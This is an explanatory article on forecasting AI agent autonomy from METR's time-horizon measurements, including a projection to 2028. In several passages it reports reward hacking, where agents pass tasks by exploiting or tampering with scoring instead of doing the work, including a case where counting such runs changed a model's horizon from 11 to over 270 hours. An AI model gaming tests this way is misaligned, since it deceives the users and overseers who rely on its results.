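# Forecasting AI autonomy two years ahead: turning capability trends into dated, testable predictions for businesses

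## How the length of work an AI agent can finish is measured

Forecasting AI autonomy means estimating how much work AI systems will be able to complete without help, and by what date. For example, a manager planning headcount or software contracts for the next two years might ask whether AI agents will do a week of the department's work unaided by the end of 2028.

That question is too vague for anyone to mark an answer right or wrong. "A week of work" might mean one forty-hour job or two hundred short jobs that add up to forty hours, and the single long job is far harder for an agent. "Do" doesn't specify how often the agent may fail. A version that someone could check in January 2029 needs a quantity (the length of the job, in hours of human work), a threshold (say, that agents finish at least eight in ten jobs of that length to the department's standard), a date and a probability. It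 also needs resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the prediction came true.

The quantity is the hardest of these to define. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, running in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Its autonomy is how long and how hard a piece of work it can finish to standard without a human stepping in. Researchers measure this by human task time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the same task. They use it as a proxy for difficulty and do not count how long the agent itself runs.

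The time a task takes a human is an indirect measure, but it puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale. Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) can't show a long-term trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems learn to do very well on each test almost as soon as it appears, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

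Most forecasts start from a measurement by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's central measure, the time horizon. Tasks are measured by how long they take a human, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. The doubling time is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double, which was about seven months in that first paper and shorter in later estimates.

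### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take a person between one minute and thirty hours. Another seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. METR added the other 66, which are single steps of a developer's work lasting one to thirty seconds, so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

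One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing the script that does it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that backtests trades, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take around one hour.

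METR then timed contractors on the tasks. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, a type of average that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Only 286 of 558 attempts on the two longer sets succeeded, so the ratings leave out about half of the attempts there. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human data.

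METR's scale uses the times of contractors who were new to each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, compares these contractors to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who already knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If those ratios held at another firm, a job that takes its senior engineer two hours would take between 10 and 36 hours on METR's scale.

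Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. This is a fair worry about the level of the horizons. If the contractors were all twice as slow as the professionals a reader has in mind, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would not change, because a constant factor does not affect a growth rate, but the predicted date for reaching a given length would shift by one doubling time.

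### Running the agents and fitting the curve

To test an agent, METR connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Staff tune this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then launch six independent runs on every task in the main set (the 2025 paper used about eight). Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may produce. Reviewers look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

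METR then scores each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks are already scored this way. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. For RE-Bench, this is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Tasks also come in families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that one type of problem doesn't dominate the result.

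The last step is the curve. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as human task time rises, along a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The parameter h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from ten hours to twenty. Kwa and colleagues do not specify base 2, but the choice of base only rescales b. METR estimates h and b separately for each agent from its successes and failures.

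OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, makes a convenient worked example, since two published values are enough to rebuild its curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, copied them from METR's report: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. So h is 137 minutes. For P to equal 0.8 at 25 minutes, the exponential term has to equal 0.25, which means that b times log2(137/25) equals ln 4. The logarithm is 2.45 and ln 4 is 1.39, so b is about 0.565. Every doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.565), or 0.57. The rest of the curve follows:

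| Human task time | Predicted success, GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The slope is shallow, so an agent with a horizon above two hours still fails a third of one-hour tasks but completes about a quarter of eight-hour ones. The 9% in the bottom row deserves little trust because it is extrapolated from the formula. The original suite had no tasks as long as forty hours.

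In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and letting the data determine the shape of the relation. The assumption held approximately over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The table's figures for 5 and 25 minutes are thus probably too far apart. GPT-5's 80% horizon also falls between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in its measured success can change the horizon a lot.

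In a March note on how much its modelling choices matter, METR (2026) thought it relatively unlikely that more complex models, including ones that let a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time, would push the estimates outside their existing confidence intervals. It suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. These corrections are modest for a prediction about whether agents can handle an hour or a week of work, but they matter more when a prediction depends on whether a published value falls just above or just below a threshold.

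### What a time horizon is not

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. On its page, METR explicitly rejects the common reading that the agent can work on its own for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent may also run all night on a task that a person would finish in a morning, but this doesn't lengthen its horizon.

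METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row are a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a manager's department spends its week on two hundred insurance claims at twelve minutes each, the relevant length is twelve minutes, and she needs to know how often an agent gets a claim right. If the department spends the week tracking down one fault in a billing system, where each repair exposes the next problem, the relevant length is close to forty hours.

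A horizon also does not measure the share of jobs that agents can do. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon on its suite does not mean that agents can do every eight-hour task, let alone the daily work of an employee who deals with colleagues and whose results no program can score.

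According to METR, the 50% means something between being able to do half of all tasks of a given length and having an even chance on each one. For example, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. (This fits the curve above, which predicts success rates from 58% down to 44% across that range.) Paying for more attempts would therefore help a business only with the tasks that had mixed results. Each task was run only a handful of times, though, and an agent that would pass a task nine times in ten would still pass six runs out of six slightly more than half the time.

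### The series up to November 2026

On this scale, the best models went from seconds to most of a working day and beyond in about seven years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists values from METR's chart as of April. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its page in May. That value is at the upper limit of what the suite could measure, so it is best read as "at least 16 hours".

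| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Lee |
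| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's page) | at least 16 hours | Faster, Please! |

GPT-5's time horizon is three hours in this table but 2 hours 17 minutes in the worked example. The model is the same, but METR changed its measurement between the two estimates. It moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. When METR (2026) announced TH1.1 in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. A prediction about "METR's time horizon" therefore has to name the version of the suite.

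The later values are also much less certain than the earlier ones. METR computes its intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from about 5 hours to 66. Cotra says this is because the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and because METR more often estimates the human time for long tasks than measures it. The model also solved so much of the suite that few tasks remained to show its upper limit. Some of the error is common to all models, since a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single model.

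METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in TH1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports the results of a new round of evaluations using the suite. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The lengths assigned to these tasks therefore depend partly on judgement.

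The headline figure so far comes from the press. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. "About a work week" is a rounded, third-hand figure, presumably for the 50% threshold, so METR's own post is the better source for the exact value and its interval. The answer to the manager's question may already be yes, two years early, if she meant a 50% horizon of forty hours on METR's tasks, but the question remains open if she meant that agents finish eight in ten of her own department's week-long jobs.

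The November update also contains weaker results on work where success can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that companies train these models with reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which works best where a computer can verify the answer, as in code, mathematics and METR's original tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult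 to establish, so a business whose work is mostly judgement has, for now, only a few scattered results and no trend to extrapolate.

A second series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The ECI is not expressed in human time, but it can also be used to check whether progress in general is speeding up or slowing down. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

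## Fitting the trend and projecting it two years ahead

The time horizons of the best models fall roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. A forecaster fits a line to those points, reads the doubling time from its slope and extends the line to the target date. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but deciding which past models to include and how far to trust the line two years out is harder and affects the forecast far more.

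### Fitting the line

METR works in two stages, according to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique that nevertheless calls the approach good modelling. METR first fits a success curve to each model separately, which gives one horizon per model. It then regresses the logarithm of those horizons on the models' release dates by ordinary least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible:

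log2 H = a + g × t

H is the horizon, t is the release date, a is the height of the line at the start of the period, and g is the number of doublings per unit of time. The doubling time D is 1/g.

Six models are enough to show how to fit and project the trend. The horizons below come from METR's January 2026 table, except for o1's, which is Lee's figure.

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon (minutes) | log2 of horizon |
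| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 40 | 5.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 8.32 |

The least-squares line through all six models rises by 0.00665 doublings a day, so the horizon doubles every 150 days. Without GPT-4, the doubling time drops to 114 days. GPT-4 has this much influence because it comes 21 months before the next model in the table. METR includes more models than these six, so its estimates differ.

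With a doubling time in hand, a forecaster needs two formulas. One gives the horizon on a chosen date, and the other gives the date at which the horizon reaches a chosen target:

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0) / D)

date = t0 + D × log2(target / H0)

H0 is the horizon at the starting date t0. Cotra made a forecast of the first kind for the end of 2026. She started from a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and a trend of slightly under two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. With a doubling time D of seven months and thirteen months to go, the formula gives 18 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run trend. A doubling time of four months would have given 48 hours.

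The second formula expresses the same disagreement as a difference in dates. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, so the horizon would reach forty hours in August 2027 if it doubles every seven months and in November 2026 if it doubles every four. Press reports put the best models' horizon at about a work week in November 2026.

Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would be off by only 3.3 doublings (log2(10)), which is 23 months if horizons double every seven months and 13 months if they double every four.

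### Which years to include

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times that differ only in the trend window, the past period from which models are included in the fit. The table also includes the 3.6-month doubling time that the press reported in November, and shows how much each doubling time would multiply the horizon.

| Trend window | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
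| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 303 times |
| Press figure, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

A doubling time of seven months, the rounded figure most people remember from METR's first paper, multiplies the time horizon by 11 over two years. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives a final time horizon about nine times as long, even from the same starting estimate for today's best models.

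METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies 23- to 114-fold growth over two years. Its table gives no interval for the window since 2024. The row for 2019 mixes two versions of the suite because METR did not rerun the oldest models on the new tasks.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. On the older suite, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Another change of tasks, like the one in November 2026, can therefore change the doubling time without any change in the AI systems.

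A long window averages out the noise in individual measurements, but if progress sped up in 2024, it blends a slow period with a fast one. A short window captures the faster pace but relies on only a few models, so each one can change the result a lot. In the extreme case of two models, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of 188 days, while the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026, implies 62 days. This difference is not good evidence that progress tripled in speed that winter.

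*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, argues for the faster pace. It estimates growth of about ten times a year, with a doubling time of four months when fitted to models from 2024 and 2025, or three months when fitted to 2025 models alone. As a check, it notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Its best guess was still that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to seven-month doublings. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of a slowdown, but one that began in autumn 2026 would hardly be visible in the data yet.

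*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the January data. They match the data about equally well but diverge strongly after it ends, so goodness of fit can't determine which one to project.

For the two years from December 2026, a doubling time of four months is a sensible central value. The increase from Lee's 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to the press figure of about 40 hours in November 2026 is a factor of 60. That is 5.9 doublings in 23.5 months, or one every four months. Newsroom America also gives four months as the pace of METR's plot before the November update. The true pace may be a little faster, because the models behind the 40-hour figure came out some time before METR reported on them. That delay could account for much of the difference between doubling times of 4 and 3.6 months.

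### From a line to a range

METR's interval of 107 to 161 days is a confidence interval for the slope, though it is easily misused as a range for the future. It describes how much the estimate might have differed if METR had drawn a different set of tasks, but doesn't allow for the next two years differing from the last two. A prediction interval, the range in which a future measurement should fall with a stated probability, has to allow for both and is therefore wider.

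Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a prediction interval for technologies whose costs fall exponentially, then tested it on historical data. They modeled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility.

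In a random walk, the gain from a good year is permanent and the next forecast starts from the latest value, whereas a regression treats the gain as a temporary deviation and its next forecast returns to the line. For example, the line through the last five models in the table above predicts a horizon of 9.5 hours for the release date of Claude Opus 4.6, but METR measured 12. A forecaster using the regression would continue from 9.5 hours, and one using the random walk from 12. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value gave more accurate forecasts on average, particularly over short periods. METR's latest values are so noisy, though, that a forecaster using them should include measurement error as a separate term.

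The width of the forecast follows from two sources of error. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past steps and projects s steps ahead. The future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K² × s. The estimated drift also has an error, with variance K²/m, and because the forecaster applies the same wrong drift at every step, this error grows in proportion to s and its variance in proportion to s². The total is:

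error variance = K² × (s + s²/m)

When s equals m, the two terms are equal. With two years of data, the forecast variance is 1.5 K² at one year and 4 K² at two years, so doubling the distance raises the standard deviation by about 63%. A longer data window reduces the second term, which comes from error in the estimated drift, but not the first, which comes from future shocks.

If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same few steps, the errors follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. When m is 5, this doubles the expected squared error.

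To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the five yearly changes up to that point and forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

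Farmer and Lafond's method worked well. Once they divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts, the errors of very different technologies, over short and long periods, followed about the same distribution. The simplest version did somewhat less well because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast improvement makes another more likely. This makes errors grow faster than they would with independent shocks, and Farmer and Lafond added a term to account for it. Some trends broke, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless.

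*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law, the best-known rule for forecasting from effort instead of time. The law relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, its forecast errors had the same sign as those of a simple time trend and were similar in size. Extrapolating AI time horizons from spending or computing power instead of dates therefore probably won't narrow the forecast range much, though nobody has run this comparison on time horizons.

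These results apply only loosely to AI. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, mostly of physical products, and excluded technologies that were not clearly improving, so their sample over-represents trends that lasted. The technologies also improved far more slowly than AI. The fastest, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, while AI time horizons double about every four months.

Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a curve and a straight line to this relation. For a technology that doubles every four months, the curve gives a K of about 1.2 doublings a year and the line gives 2.3. Both figures are extrapolations, because that pace is about two and a half times as fast as DNA sequencing, which had a K of about 1.2 in the same units.

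METR's own points suggest a slightly lower K, about 1.0 doubling a year. This estimate uses the five steps between successive models from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, subtracting the average growth from each step and adjusting for the unequal gaps between release dates. Five steps are very few, but the figure is close to the lower of the two extrapolations.

### Adding measurement error

The starting value of the projection is uncertain. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The upper end was 2.3 times the estimate, a difference of 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months on a trend that doubles every four months. On the older task suite, the upper end had been 4.4 times the estimate.

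The slope of the full series is steadier. METR's estimates for individual models changed by as much as 57% between the two suites, but the doubling time since 2019 only went from 195.8 to 196.5 days. The choice of success curve also appears to affect the trend fairly little. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* points out that many curves other than the logistic also produce an exponential trend.

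Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem because they change the slope of the trend line. METR reported in its March 2026 note that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut at the recent end of the window is about a third of a doubling. Over the two years from the start of 2024, that would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by about four days, a small change compared with the effect of choosing another window.

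Errors in estimated human times could distort the trend's slope more. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take people eight hours or more. If its staff consistently overestimate how long people need for such tasks, recent horizons are too long and the doubling time is too short. Underestimates would have the opposite effect.

The projection below uses a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, which matches the factor of 2.3 at the edge of a 95% interval. It includes this error twice, because today's horizon and the horizon at the end of the period are both measured, and METR will probably use different tasks by then.

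### A check against Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a second way to estimate the doubling time. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Together, these figures imply about three doublings a year, or one every four months.

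The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the two series aren't independent. Others derived the five-point rule from models that METR had already measured. The rule is also approximate. At four points per doubling, the same calculation gives 3.2 months, and at six it gives 4.8.

The rule also concerns the 80% horizon, while the projection uses the 50% horizon. The two grow at the same rate only if the steepness of the success curve stays constant. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and the bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The two horizons may already be diverging. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that Claude Opus 4.6 lies on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 in the 80% chart, whereas its 50% value had jumped.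 Another wrote that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% values.

A broader index helps in judging such jumps. When METR published a time horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, some readers took it as a break in the trend. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on Epoch's index, which covers much more than software tasks. If so, the 16-hour estimate is better treated as a noisy point near the existing trend line than as a reason to shorten the doubling time.

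The level can also be roughly checked against an estimate, cited by Naam, from Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Using Anthropic's internal version of the index, Todd estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to the work week reported in the press.

### The projection to the end of 2028

The quantity projected here is the highest 50% time horizon that METR would report by each date, on tasks like its own, if its suite had enough long tasks to measure it. The projection rests on these assumptions:

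| Assumption | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 40 hours on 20 November 2026 | Press reports of "about a work week" |
| Doubling time | 4 months, constant | Growth since o1; Epoch's index |
| Window for the drift (m) | 2 years | December 2024 to November 2026 |
| Volatility (K) | 1 doubling a year | Five steps between METR's measurements |
| Measurement error | Standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, at the start and again at the end | METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 |
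| Shape | Normal distribution of log2 horizon, with independent shocks | Simplification |

Companies also have to keep releasing their best models, and METR has to keep testing them, with about the same delay as today.

The period from 20 November 2026 to 31 December 2028 is 25.4 months, or 2.11 years. At four months per doubling, that is 6.34 doublings, so the median is 40 × 2^6.34, or about 3,200 hours. The variance is 2.11 + 2.11²/2 for the random walk plus 0.6² + 0.6² for measurement, or 5.07 in total, so the standard deviation is 2.25 doublings. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 1.28 standard deviations from the median, which here is 2.9 doublings, or a factor of about 7.4 in each direction. For the end of 2027, the same steps give 3.33 doublings, a standard deviation of 1.57 doublings and a factor of four in each direction.

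| Date | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2027 | 100 hours (2.5 working weeks) | 400 hours (10 weeks) | 1,600 hours (40 weeks) |
| 31 December 2028 | 440 hours (11 weeks) | 3,200 hours (80 weeks) | 24,000 hours (about 12 years) |

The 10th percentile for 2028 corresponds to an average doubling time of 7.3 months, which is roughly what would happen if the pace immediately fell back to the old trend. The 90th percentile requires a doubling every 2.7 months.

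A constant pace is the assumption most open to doubt, and the evidence points both ways. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The author of *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown over the same two years. The medians respond to changes in the main assumptions as follows:

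| Change to the projection | Median, end of 2027 | Median, end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time of 88.6 days | 960 hours | 17,000 hours |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 520 hours | 5,300 hours |
| Doubling time of 130.8 days | 340 hours | 2,400 hours |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 150 hours | 490 hours |
| Starting point 2.3 times lower | 175 hours | 1,400 hours |

The range may still be too narrow. Persistent shocks like those Farmer and Lafond found would widen it, as would higher volatility. With K at 1.2, the 10th percentile for 2028 drops to about 300 hours and the 90th rises to about 34,000. The starting value is a rounded press figure, so anyone who uses the projection should replace it with the exact one from the November post by Kinniment and colleagues and rerun the two formulas above.

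The distribution also gives the probability of reaching any threshold. A horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, is two doublings above the starting point, and the median for the end of 2027 is 3.33 doublings above the starting point. The threshold is therefore 0.85 standard deviations below the median, and the probability of reaching it by the end of 2027 is about 80%. The probability of reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, by the end of 2028 is about 62%, and the central line reaches that length in October 2028.

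The 2027 figures deserve more confidence than the 2028 ones, both because they are nearer and because they involve task lengths that are easier to measure. METR would have to estimate the human time for almost any 2,000-hour task, since hiring several people to spend a year each on the same problem is hardly practical. The 160 hours predicted for the end of 2027 is much closer to a length that someone could time.

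## Why a doubling trend can mislead

A doubling trend can mislead in two ways. The measurement can fail, so that the trend line bends even though AI systems are improving at the same pace as before. The pace itself can also change after the forecaster has drawn the line, even if the measurement is sound. Longer test tasks and cleaner scoring would fix a faulty measurement, but past data cannot rule out a change of pace.

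### When the measurement fails

METR's January 2026 suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, according to METR. Only five take 16 hours or more. These few long tasks were enough when the best models had horizons of an hour or two, because METR could see where the models began to fail, but they are far too few to measure a model whose horizon is a working week.

Suppose two agents have success curves as steep as GPT-5's, but one has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the other 80. On the five longest tasks, counted as 16 hours each, the curves predict that the weaker agent solves 3.4 on average and the stronger one 3.9. Across all 31 long tasks, with the other 26 counted as 11 hours each, the totals are about 23 and 26. A full doubling of the horizon, which takes about four months on the recent trend, therefore adds about three solved tasks. If the tasks were independent,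 chance alone would move the total by about 2.5 tasks (one standard deviation).

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were about as fragile. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimated horizon from the roughly 14.5 hours reported at the time to roughly 8 or 20 hours. The gap between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or five months of progress. The full 95% interval, from about 5 to 66 hours, covers 15 months of progress.

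Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one 160-hour attempt would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off their jobs for one. METR therefore estimates most human completion times above eight hours instead of measuring them.

Cheating creates a different kind of ambiguity, because evaluators can't tell from a reward hack whether the agent could have done the task honestly. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The difference is at least 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress.

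For most businesses, the lower figure is more relevant, since a customer gains nothing from software that passes its tests by tampering with them. That figure may still understate what the model could do if its developer trained it not to cheat. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, counting cheating as failure also makes progress look slower than counting it as success does. A prediction about a published horizon should therefore specify how cheating counts.

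The test software can also affect the result. In January, METR moved its evaluations from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, which suggests that some models are sensitive to the prompts and tools around them.

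The new tasks affected the results more than the new software did. The change of suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, which raised the implied growth over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold. The new value of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak reassurance. As METR points out, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. Replacing about a third of the tasks, revising some others and measuring fewer models was enough to move the estimate almost to the edge of the interval. An apparent change of pace is more credible if it also appears in measurements that use other tasks.

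### Exponential, S-curve or something faster

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made such a comparison using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to each measure. To imitate forecasting, it fitted each curve to the early data only, checked the predictions against the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

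Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives a model only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

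Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. None of its eight candidates was an S-curve, in which growth starts exponential and then levels off, and five could only bend upwards. The study is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but it gives little evidence on whether the faster pace will last.

Early data can't settle this because an S-curve and an exponential are nearly the same curve at the start. A simple S-curve for the horizon is:

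H(t) = L / (1 + (L/H0 − 1) × 2^(−t/D))

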